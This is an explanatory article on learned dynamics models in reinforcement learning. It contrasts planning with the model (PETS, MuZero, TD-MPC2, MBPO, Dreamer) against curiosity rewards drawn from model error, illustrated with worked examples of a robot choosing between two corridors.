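# Learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning: planning with the model versus drawing reward from it

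## What a learned dynamics model is and the two uses made of it

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. Many agents also learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An agent can use this model to plan, by predicting what an action would lead to before taking it. It can also give itself a reward wherever the model predicts poorly, so that it collects the experience the model lacks. Researchers call this second method curiosity. The two methods have most of their components in common, but they can lead the same agent to different places, as an example small enough to work by hand shows.

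Suppose a robot is at a junction of two corridors, and its designers want it to reach its charging dock. It has gone left fifty times and right once. The left corridor has a swinging door that sometimes sticks, so the robot reached the dock on thirty of those trips and rolled back to the junction on the other twenty. Its one trip to the right ended in a store room, one step from the junction.

### States, rewards and values

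The robot's position is its *state*, and "go left" and "go right" are its *actions*. In a medical problem, the state might be a patient's health and the action a choice of drug (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action, the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. *Extrinsic* reward defines the task and comes from the environment or its designer. The robot gets an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else.

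Chasing only the next reward would make for a short-sighted agent, so the usual aim is to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, which is 100 in this case. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have an expected return above 1/(1−γ). The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy, and a *value function* gives the value of every state.

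A *model-free* agent learns its value function or policy directly from how well things turn out in real experience, without learning how the environment works.

### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

Each step leaves a record of four things: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Fitting a dynamics model to a pile of these records is ordinary supervised learning, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe. The pair (s, a) is the question and s′ is the known answer. When there are only a few states, the simplest model is a table of counts:

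T̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

The estimate is the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to s′. For the robot, going left leads to the dock with probability 30/50, or 0.6, and back to the junction with probability 0.4. Going right leads to the store room with probability 1/1, or 1.0. This is the highest probability in the table, but it is based on a single trip, which the probability alone doesn't show.

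Tables also quickly become impractical, because their size grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. Neural networks have largely replaced them. A network can make a reasonable guess about an unrecorded state if it resembles recorded ones. When the inputs are as rich as camera images, the network usually compresses them first and predicts in the compressed, or *latent*, state. Such a model is called a *world model*, though papers from around 1990 use the term for any learned dynamics model, including tables. Moerland and colleagues also describe backward models, which predict a state's likely predecessors, and *inverse* models, which infer the action from two successive states. Forward models are by far the most common, and "dynamics model" here always means a forward model.

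### The loop and the planner

Planning and curiosity use the model in the same loop. The agent acts, records what happened, fits the model to the records, uses the model to revise its behaviour, and acts again. Latyshev and Panov (2023) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that in both cases only real transitions can train the model, because it has to capture the real dynamics. The policy, however, can learn from real transitions, transitions the model generates, or a mixture.

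The policy determines where the agent goes, and therefore what data the model learns from and what it gets right, which in turn affects the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber trained a controller network (the policy) alongside a model network. He saw an advantage in the model concentrating on the parts of the environment the controller actually meets. He also warned of deadlock, in which the controller keeps repeating one action and the model never learns what the alternatives would have done.

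*Planning* means using the model's predictions to choose actions or improve a policy without acting in the real environment. Moerland and colleagues attribute its advantage to reversibility. A robot in a real building has to carry on from wherever it ends up, but in the model it can try the left corridor, jump straight back to the junction, and try the right.

With γ = 0.9 the sum is short. Suppose the robot keeps going left until it reaches the dock, where the task ends. The value V of standing at the junction must then satisfy

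V = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × V

which gives V ≈ 0.94. Going right first earns nothing, costs a step to the store room and another step back, and leaves the robot where it began, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.76. The planner goes left.

The planner will go left again tomorrow. Each new trip improves its estimate of how often the door sticks, but its estimate for the right corridor doesn't change. Perhaps the right corridor leads to the dock nine times in ten, and the one recorded trip was the exception. The planner may never find this out even though its arithmetic is correct, which is a small example of Schmidhuber's deadlock.

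### The curious agent and two kinds of uncertainty

A curious agent uses the same model but draws its reward from how wrong the model's predictions are, or how little data supports them. The most direct measure is *prediction error*, the distance between the predicted and the observed next state. If the dock is coded as 1 and every other place as 0, the model's prediction for the left corridor is 0.6. The squared error is 0.16 when the robot gets through the door and 0.36 when the door sticks, and it averages 0.24 over many trips.

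If the door really does stick at random, another thousand trips would not bring that average down. Researchers call this *aleatoric uncertainty*, meaning randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. Doubt about the right corridor is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data, and a few more trips would remove most of it. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, drew much the same distinction without using either term, separating the parts of an environment that are inherently unpredictable from the parts where one can still expect the model to improve.

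Prediction error lumps the two together. A common way to get at the epistemic part alone is to train several models and look at where they differ. Each of K models f₁, …, f_K starts from different random settings and often trains on a different random sample of the records. *Ensemble disagreement* is the variance of their predictions:

D(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄(s, a) is the average of the K predictions, and the double bars measure distance when a state has several components. (Some implementations divide by K − 1 instead.) Where records are plentiful, the models have all settled near the same average outcome, and D is close to zero even if single outcomes are random. Where records are scarce, the differences in their starting points and samples still show.

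Suppose the robot has five models, each trained on 51 trips drawn at random, with replacement, from the 51 on record. For the left corridor they might predict 0.54, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.68, so D, the variance of the predictions, is 0.004. A sample of this size misses the single right-hand trip about 36% of the time. If two of the five models miss it, they still output their starting guess of 0.5 for the right corridor, while the other three predict 0 because that trip ended in the store room. D for the right corridor is then 0.06, fifteen times as large. An agent rewarded with D, and not for reaching the dock, keeps going right until it has made enough trips there for D to fall to about the level of the left corridor.

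D is only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though. If all five networks make the same wrong prediction, D will be small even in a place the robot has never been.

Latyshev and Panov list both prediction error and ensemble variance among the signals that curious agents use. The robot can compute the variance from the models alone, while it is still at the junction, but it has to make the trip before it can compute the error, which requires the real next state.

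### A forecast of reward and a new reward

Many world models include a *reward predictor*, an output that forecasts extrinsic reward. It is an ordinary part of the model, though its name can be confused with the practice of drawing reward from the model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines a model as the transition law plus the reward function. Moerland and colleagues treat the reward function as the easier of the two to learn, because it adds only one number to the prediction. The planner at the junction needed the reward predictor because, without a forecast of 1 at the dock, the model would have predicted where each corridor leads but given the planner no basis for choosing between them.

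An *intrinsic reward* is a reward the agent computes for itself rather than receiving from the task. In the case of curiosity, the agent computes it from the model's errors or from disagreement within an ensemble of models. If the model became perfect, the reward predictor would still predict 1 for the dock, but ensemble disagreement would be zero everywhere, and so would any intrinsic reward that depended on it.

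In Schmidhuber's controller-and-model system, special inputs signaled "pain and pleasure" to the controller. The model network learned to predict these along with all the other inputs, so it was also a reward predictor. As a separate extension, he suggested giving the controller an intrinsic reward, in the form of additional reinforcement whenever the model's predictions did not match reality.

Many agents add the intrinsic reward to the task reward. Latyshev and Panov note that this sum defines a slightly different problem from the original task, so the best policy for the sum may not be the best policy for the task. The alternative is to keep two policies, one that learns from intrinsic reward alone and gathers data, and another that learns the task.

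### Counting real interaction

Both uses are meant to reduce the need for real experience, which is often hard to collect. Robots wear out, and a clinical trial cannot be run a million times. *Sample efficiency* is how little real interaction an agent needs to reach a given performance. *Sample complexity* is a stricter version used by theorists, which Chen and colleagues define as the minimum number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold.

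Comparisons of efficiency depend on which interaction is counted. Suppose one robot explores a building for 1,000 steps before anyone gives it a task, then needs 10 more steps to master the route to the dock. A second robot has the dock as its goal from the first step and masters the route in 300. The second robot is more than three times as efficient if we count *total interaction* (300 steps against 1,010). The first is 30 times as efficient if we count only *task-directed interaction*, meaning steps taken in pursuit of the task once it is known (10 steps against 300).

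Both counts are valid. Chen and colleagues remark that an agent can often reuse a learned model on new tasks without further interaction, which is the main reason to count the exploration separately. Over ten tasks of the same difficulty, the exploring robot needs 1,100 steps in all, while a robot that starts afresh each time needs 3,000. With only one task, this reason does not apply, and the exploration steps count like any others.

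### Origins

Both uses of a learned model in reinforcement learning took recognizable shape around 1990. Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) presented Dyna, a family of agents that learn from both real steps and steps they simulate in a learned model. His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* later gave a shorter account of the results, including a version that added a bonus for actions the agent had not tried in a long time. This bonus resembles a curiosity reward, but it depended on elapsed time rather than on the model's errors.

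In Munich, meanwhile, Schmidhuber was pairing a controller with a model network, using the model for both planning and reward. In his retrospective *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020) dates to 1990 both his use of such a pair to plan several steps ahead and his rewarding the controller for the model's errors. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) was devoted to the second idea, curiosity. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* then rewarded the model's improvement instead of its error. In that paper, Schmidhuber described Dyna as a way to limit the number of real-world experiences an agent needs. He objected that Dyna and its contemporaries gathered data for their models by ad hoc means, usually random search, and so wasted time on parts of the world that the model already predicted well or would never predict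 better.

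## The case for planning with the model

The main reason researchers give for planning with a learned model is that real experience is scarce. A simulated step takes little computation, so an agent should run each recorded transition through a model many times before collecting another from the environment.

The agent in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) generated 400 simulated rollouts and updated its policy 20 to 40 times for every real step. Most model-free algorithms become unstable with that many updates. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, are more concerned with safety. A half-trained policy on a physical robot needs someone to prevent accidents, reset the scene after each attempt and supply the reward in real time, so they would rather train the policy entirely inside a model.

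Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reached the same position through work on games. Programs that search ahead had beaten world champions at checkers, chess, Go and poker, but all relied on the rules of the game or an accurate simulator. With a learned model, the same kind of search could work on problems that have no simulator.

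There is also the argument from reuse, and Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, give its basis: a dynamics model doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose the designers of the robot at the junction move its dock into the store room. The table of counts is as good as before, since moving the dock doesn't change where the corridors lead. The planner redoes its sum with the new reward, and going right is now worth 1. A model-free agent with the old values, 0.94 for left and 0.76 for right, would keep going left until enough wasted trips had corrected them. (This assumes that someone tells the planner where the dock is now.)

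Researchers who accept all this still disagree about when to plan. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, divides the methods into planning at decision time and Dyna-style rollouts. An agent that plans at decision time searches for a good action in its current state. An agent that uses Dyna-style rollouts plans in the background, practising on simulated experience to improve a policy that it can later apply without search.

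### Model-predictive control and the cross-entropy method

The standard way to plan at decision time is *model-predictive control*. The agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over the next T steps, carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Since every plan starts from a real state, errors in one plan's predictions do not carry over into the next.

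PETS, the system that Chua and colleagues built, applies this to simulated robots. Its model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network outputs a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the change in the state, with a mean and a variance, where a simpler network would output a single guess. For one component of the state, the training loss is

(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ²

where s′ is the observed outcome, μ the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. A network can shrink the first term by predicting a larger variance, but then the second term grows. The best trade-off is a variance that matches how much the outcomes really scatter, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. Each network also trains on its own random resample of the records, as the robot's five models did.

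The first trial uses random actions. After that, PETS retrains the ensemble on all the records before each trial, and at every step of the trial it does the following:

1. It draws several hundred candidate action sequences, each T steps long, from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For each candidate it makes 20 copies of the current state, called *particles*, and assigns each particle to one of the five networks. At every step, the assigned network predicts a distribution and the particle moves to a random draw from it.
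3. It adds up the reward along each particle's path and averages the totals over the 20 particles. This is the candidate's score.
4. It keeps the best-scoring candidates, refits the mean and variance of the sampling distribution to them, and draws a new batch. It repeats this for a few rounds.
5. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, records what happened, and starts again.

The repeated rounds of drawing, selecting and refitting are called the *cross-entropy method*. An example with one action shows how quickly it narrows the search. Suppose the action is a speed, and the model predicts the most reward at 0.8. The sampling distribution starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it gives the candidates −1.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3. The best two are 0.7 and 1.3, so the refitted distribution has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.3. Suppose the next five candidates are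 0.65, 0.85, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The best two are 0.65 and 0.85, so after two rounds the standard deviation is 0.1 and the mean is 0.75, which is within 0.05 of the best speed.

Random shooting is a simpler alternative to the cross-entropy method. It draws all the candidates at once from a fixed distribution and takes the best. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, using the true simulator in place of the learned model so that only the search differed. Each method drew 2,500 candidates per decision. The cross-entropy method drew them in five rounds of 500 and earned significantly more reward.

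They also tried two ways of pairing particles with networks: each particle either draws a new network at every step or keeps the same one for the whole rollout. Keeping the same one treats each network as a complete hypothesis about how the environment works and separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The scatter among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the differences between the networks' averages are epistemic.

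Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With 2,500 candidates, 20 particles and a horizon of, say, 25 steps, choosing one action takes 1.25 million one-step predictions. Chua and colleagues put the time limit for robots at about 50 milliseconds per decision, and they suggested training a policy from the model to avoid searching at every step. Their first attempts, which passed gradients through the model, did not produce an effective algorithm.

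### MuZero's tree search

PETS draws candidates at random because a robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways. Board games and Atari video games have a finite list of moves, so a program can build a tree of possible futures and search mostly the promising branches. MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues, does this with a learned model in place of the rules.

The model consists of three functions. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. It need not encode the position of the pieces, and the dynamics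 function need not predict what the board or screen will look like. Researchers call a model trained this way *value equivalent*.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a few hundred simulations from the current position. In each one it walks down the tree it has built so far, picking at every node the move with the highest score:

Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return of the simulations that tried move a, P(a) is the probability that the prediction function gives to a, N(a) counts the simulations that tried a, and N is the total for all moves at that node. (In the full formula the constant grows with N, but over 800 simulations it only rises from 1.25 to 1.29.)

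Suppose the robot at the junction used this search and had run nine simulations, eight of them to the left. Left has Q = 0.9 and P = 0.6, and right has Q = 0.7 and P = 0.4. The score for left is 0.9 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3/9 = 1.15, and the score for right is 0.7 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.45. The tenth simulation therefore goes right, although left has done better so far. This exploration takes place inside the model, so it cannot correct a wrong prediction about the right corridor.

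When a simulation reaches a node with no recorded outcome for the chosen move, MuZero calls the dynamics and prediction functions once each, adds the new node to the tree, and uses the result to update every Q on the path back up. After all the simulations, it plays a move according to how often they tried each one. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi, and 50 in Atari games.

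The results of the search are also training data. MuZero samples a stretch of recorded play, applies the dynamics function to the moves actually made for K = 5 steps, and minimises

Σₖ [ lʳ(observed reward, predicted reward) + lᵛ(later return, predicted value) + lᵖ(search policy, predicted policy) ]

plus a small penalty on large weights. Each l measures the mismatch between its two arguments. The last term trains the network to propose straight away the moves that the search arrived at after hundreds of simulations, and a better proposal then makes the next search more effective. In Atari the "later return" is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. In board games it is simply the final result.

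A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from stored games, without any new play, by repeating the search on them with the newest network. It uses the resulting policies as targets in 80% of its updates and samples each stored state 20 times as often as standard MuZero.

Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the amount of search in the trained MuZero to test how much of its strength comes from searching during play and how much from what the network learned in training. In Go, more search kept helping, even at 10 seconds per move when training had used about a tenth of a second, and the learned model did as well as a perfect one. In Atari, performance rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. A single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first suggestion, already did well. They suggest that the Atari models may be less accurate. But by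 the end of training the policy network had apparently learned most of what the search could add, which is a reason to plan in the background rather than during play.

### TD-MPC2's short rollout and learned value

Model-predictive control has a blind spot. If the dock is ten steps away and the planner predicts only three steps ahead, every candidate plan earns zero and the planner cannot tell them apart. PETS deals with this by using a longer horizon. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, kept the horizon short and added a learned estimate of everything that comes after it. The score of a candidate plan is

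r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

where the rewards come from the reward predictor, z₃ is the predicted latent state after three steps, and Q(z₃, a₃), the *terminal value*, estimates the return from taking action a₃ there and behaving well afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a plan that moves the robot three steps closer leaves it seven steps from the dock, in a state worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so the plan scores 0.39. A plan that moves it three steps the wrong way scores 0.21. Both plans earned nothing within the three steps, but the planner can now rank them.

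*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) shows how much depends on that last term. Its planner used TD-MPC2's trained dynamics model without the reward and value predictors, and scored plans by a cost on the state decoded from the latent. On two pendulum swing-up tasks, planning with horizons of up to 10 steps did little better than random actions. The planner needed horizons of 20 to 50 steps to succeed. At those lengths, the version that receives the physical state as input matched the full system, which looks only three steps ahead. The version that receives camera images did much worse than that at every horizon, because its errors built up along the rollout.

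TD-MPC2 has five parts, all fairly small networks: an encoder that turns an observation into a latent state z, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, the value function Q, and a policy. It learns all of them except the policy by minimising one loss over short stretches of recorded experience:

Σₜ λᵗ [ ‖predicted z − encoded z‖² + CE(predicted reward, reward) + CE(predicted value, value target) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss. TD-MPC2 uses it because it predicts rewards and values by classification, which keeps the loss at a similar scale across tasks with very large and very small rewards. λ is at most 1 and gives later steps less weight. The value target is the observed reward plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. The loss has no term for reconstructing the observation. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not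 necessarily lead to good control.

At each decision, TD-MPC2 searches with MPPI, a close relative of the cross-entropy method that refits its distribution to a weighted average of the candidate action sequences. The search usually starts from the previous step's solution, shifted forward by one step, and takes some of its candidates from the policy. The usual settings are 512 candidates, six rounds and a horizon of three steps, which require 9,216 predicted latent states for every action. That is under one percent of the figure worked out above for PETS, but still thousands of times the computation needed to run a policy directly.

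### Dyna's update, with short rollouts

Dyna adds simulated updates to ordinary value learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, its estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After a transition it adjusts this number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened, and α sets how far to move towards the new one. Model-free and Dyna agents both apply the rule to real transitions, but a Dyna agent also updates its model. It then picks some states and actions it has met before, uses the model to look up what would follow, and applies the same rule to those simulated transitions.

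Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row before the dock, all estimates start at zero, α = 1 and γ = 0.9. On the robot's first trip, only the last step earns a reward, so only Q(C, forward) changes, to 1. A model-free robot needs a second trip to raise Q(B, forward) to 0.9 and a third to raise Q(A, forward) to 0.81, for a total of nine real steps. A Dyna robot has all three transitions in its model after the first trip. It can simulate the step from B to C and then the step from A to B, reaching the same values with three real steps and two simulated ones.

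*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats Dyna as the point where an idea of the psychologist Kenneth Craik entered reinforcement learning. Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small working model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them.

MBPO, the algorithm of Janner and colleagues, is Dyna with neural networks and longer simulations. Its model is an ensemble of seven networks like those in PETS, and they predict the reward as well as the next state. The agent repeats these steps:

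1. It acts in the real environment and stores the transition.
2. It picks 400 states at random from everything it has stored. From each one it simulates k steps with its current policy, choosing one of the networks at random to make each prediction.
3. It updates its policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions.

The rollouts are *branched*, meaning they can start from any real state in the record, not only from the start of the task, so a 1,000-step task doesn't require a 1,000-step simulation. Janner and colleagues start with k = 1, as in Dyna, and on some tasks increase it to 15 or 25 as the model improves. They don't increase it further because predictions drift further from reality with every step.

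The learning algorithm is an *actor-critic* method. The critic is a network that estimates Q and trains on much the same target as Dyna's rule. The actor is the policy, which learns to choose actions for which the critic estimates high values. The version used, soft actor-critic, also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices.

Janner and colleagues tested whether replaying real transitions more often could replace the model. They ran soft actor-critic with as many updates per real step as MBPO but no simulated data, and it learned only marginally faster than usual and could not match MBPO. They attribute the difference to overfitting, which is less of a risk when the model keeps producing fresh transitions. They also found that one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. So a good deal of MBPO's gain comes from the variety of the simulated data, and looking many steps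 ahead adds less than one might expect.

### Dreamer's imagined rollouts

The Dreamer agents, a series led by Danijar Hafner, also train a policy in the background, but they learn from images. Versions up to DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, use a *recurrent state-space model*. *DreamTest* (2026) describes its state as a recurrent hidden state h, which carries a memory of what has happened so far, and a stochastic latent state z. The *posterior* infers z from h and the current observation, while the *prior* predicts z from h alone.

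As the robot heads for the swinging door, its recurrent state records that it turned left. The prior gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "stuck" 0.4. When the camera image arrives, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the true outcome. An imagined rollout has no camera image, so the model draws z from the prior, and the door opens in about six out of ten rollouts.

The main terms of the training loss are

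−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + β KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

where x is the observation, r the reward, and c indicates whether the episode continues. The first three terms reward the model for reconstructing each of these from its state. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the posterior q with the prior p, so it trains the prior to anticipate what the observation will reveal. In the door example the divergence is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, when the door opens and −ln 0.4, or 0.92, when it sticks. Even a perfect prior averages 0.67, because the door sticks at random.

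Once the model is good enough, the agent starts from states it has really visited and imagines what happens next. The actor picks an action, the prior supplies the next z, the reward predictor supplies a reward, and so on for 15 steps in DreamerV3. The critic learns to predict the *λ-return*, which the agent computes backwards from the end of the imagined rollout:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

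Here vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state, and at the last step R is that estimate. With λ = 0 the target uses one imagined reward and then the critic's estimate, while with λ = 1 it uses all the imagined rewards and the critic's estimate only at the end. Values in between mix the two. The actor then raises the probability of actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate. Since the critic accounts for rewards after the fifteenth step, it serves the same purpose as TD-MPC2's terminal value.

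Dreamer 4, the system of Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, keeps this plan but replaces the model with a transformer of 1.6 billion parameters, which predicts video frames compressed by a separate network of 400 million parameters. Training has three phases. In the first, the model learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, it also learns to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks and the players' actions, which yields a first policy by imitation. In the third, the world model stays fixed while the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The policy update depends only on whether an imagined action did better or worse than the critic predicted, not on the size of the difference. A further term keeps the policy close to the imitated one.

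The goal was to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Earlier agents, including DreamerV3, had done this by playing the game, but Dreamer 4 was the first to do it from recorded play alone. In 1,000 episodes of an hour each, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29%. The policy after the third phase was more successful and faster than the imitated policy from the second, and its advantage was larger on harder steps. Planning therefore improved on copying the players without any new interaction with the game.

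The agent still did not plan all the way to a diamond. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play at 20 actions a second. To get through the other 20 minutes, it relied on a fixed list of intermediate tasks that the researchers wrote and gave it one at a time.

Dreamer 4 also needs a lot of computation. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised AI processors. On a single high-end graphics processor it generates 21 frames per second, and Minecraft runs at 20, so imagining a minute of play takes about as long as playing it. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lists the slower sampling as the main drawback compared with earlier Dreamers. The argument that simulated experience is easier to get than real experience is therefore weak for a video game. It is stronger for a physical robot, which can't run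 as hundreds of copies and can hurt people while it learns.

Hafner and colleagues also found that most of the training video doesn't need action labels. They trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied actions for only 100. This model got 85% and 100% of the benefit of full labelling on two standard measures of how closely predicted video matches real video. In another test, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world, and the model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions of the game that it had seen only in unlabelled video. If this holds outside games, a planner could learn mostly from existing video and would need very little interaction of its own.

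### What each design predicts and what a decision costs

| System | Where it plans | What the model predicts | Rollout length | Computation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | At the moment of action | Next physical state | A fixed horizon chosen in advance | Thousands of candidate sequences, 20 particles each |
| MuZero | At the moment of action, and again for training targets | Reward, value and policy | 5 steps in training; the search can go deeper | 800 simulations in board games, 50 in Atari |
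| TD-MPC2 | At the moment of action | Next latent state, reward and value | 3 steps, then a terminal value | About 9,200 latent predictions |
| MBPO | In the background | Next physical state and reward | 1 to 25 steps | One pass through the policy |
| DreamerV3 | In the background | A latent state that can reconstruct the image, and reward | 15 steps, then a critic | One update of the latent state and one pass through the policy |
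| Dreamer 4 | In the background | Compressed video frames and reward | Imagined video, then a critic | One pass through the compressor and the transformer |

What a model predicts affects how easily it can be reused for new tasks. PETS learns only the dynamics and takes its reward function from its programmers, so it can plan for a new task as soon as it is given a new reward function. MuZero's model learns whatever helps to predict one game's rewards, values and moves, and nothing in its training preserves details that might matter for a different goal. TD-MPC2 lies between the two, because its model must predict its own next latent state but builds that state around reward and value. Hansen and colleagues trained one such model on 70 tasks and then trained it further on ten new ones. It still needed real interaction, but with 20,000 steps it did about twice as well as an agent that started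 from scratch.

Leaving reward out of a model is another way to keep it reusable. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), the agent plans toward a goal image by minimising the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state, so changing the goal requires only a new image. For navigation, it plans with model-predictive control and the cross-entropy method, essentially as PETS did in 2018, but over latents derived from a large pretrained vision model.

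### The designs of 2026

*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes Dreamer and TD-MPC2 as the leaders of the two main families of methods for continuous control, and considers TD-MPC2 the stronger. It takes the progression from Dreamer to TD-MPC2 as evidence that using a model at decision time can work better than using it only in training, but requires more computation per action. This evidence is suggestive at best. The two systems also differ in what their models predict, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning at decision time. MuZero's experiments isolate it better because they vary the search and keep the network fixed, and their results for Go and Atari were opposite.

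Much of the newest work on TD-MPC2 is about its planner. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) keeps the combination of a strong planner, a latent model and a value estimate at the end of the rollout. Like MuZero, it trains its reward and value predictors on latent states rolled forward by the dynamics model as well as on freshly encoded ones, so the training inputs resemble those used in planning. *Dream-MPC* (2026) improves the actions directly by following the gradient of the predicted return, whereas TD-MPC2 samples candidates and keeps the best ones without using the model's gradients.

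A robot has to choose each action within one control cycle, or the action will suit a state that no longer exists. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) therefore extends TD-MPC2 to plan only at some steps. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports similar behavior in a very different system, Agima, a single large model that generates pictures of possible futures and reasons about them before acting. During reinforcement learning, Agima came to imagine ahead only after a failure, and to compare alternative futures mainly at critical decisions. Both results suggest that many decisions are easy enough for a policy to handle without search.

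### Where the planner's data comes from

Schmidhuber's objection to how Dyna gathered its data still applies to most later systems, although they use their data far better. PETS starts with a trial of random actions and then does whatever its planner recommends. MuZero adds noise to its search and samples its moves from the visit counts, with more randomness early in training. MBPO and TD-MPC2 reward their policies for staying somewhat random. Dreamer 4 collects no data of its own and depends on recordings of human players. In all of these systems, the data come mostly from an agent or person pursuing the task, and the rest come from random behavior.

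PETS could have explored better, because its ensemble could tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues pointed out that a program unable to do this might chase random outcomes in the hope of learning from them. They noted that the distinction would be especially useful for directing exploration, but left that for future work.

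## The case for drawing reward from the model

A planner ranks possible futures by the reward it predicts for them. If the robot at the junction had never reached its dock, every recorded reward would be 0, the reward predictor would learn to output 0 everywhere, and no plan would look better than any other. A model-free robot would have the same problem, because its value estimates don't change until it receives a first reward. Researchers who favour curiosity rewards think many real problems start without any reward.

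### Acting before any reward has arrived

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, argue that reaching a goal by chance is realistic only in the simplest environments. In one of their tests, a nine-room map in the video game Doom, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room, even the best route takes about 350 steps. Random exploration becomes impractical on much shorter routes. If a goal requires one exact sequence of ten moves, with four choices at each step, an agent that acts at random finds it about once in a million attempts.

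Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for getting closer to the goal. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) objects that such rewards are hard to design well and that nobody can write them by hand for every environment. They can also mislead the learner. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) gives the example of a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. A reward for getting closer would teach him to crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm. He needs to push a chair over and climb it, but he can't stand up yet. Oudeyer thinks the baby should forget the sweets and play, since a few months of play will teach him to walk, climb and move chairs.

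Oudeyer describes a robot experiment with the same structure. A ball lay out of the robot's reach, but a joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push the ball. Random arm movements almost never touched the joystick, so a reward for moving the ball would have stayed at 0. The robot instead set itself many goals and practised those on which it was improving fastest. It worked on moving its hand, came across the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours could move the ball. (Its reward measured progress towards goals and not the errors of a dynamics model, so the experiment supports curiosity in general more than any formula below.)

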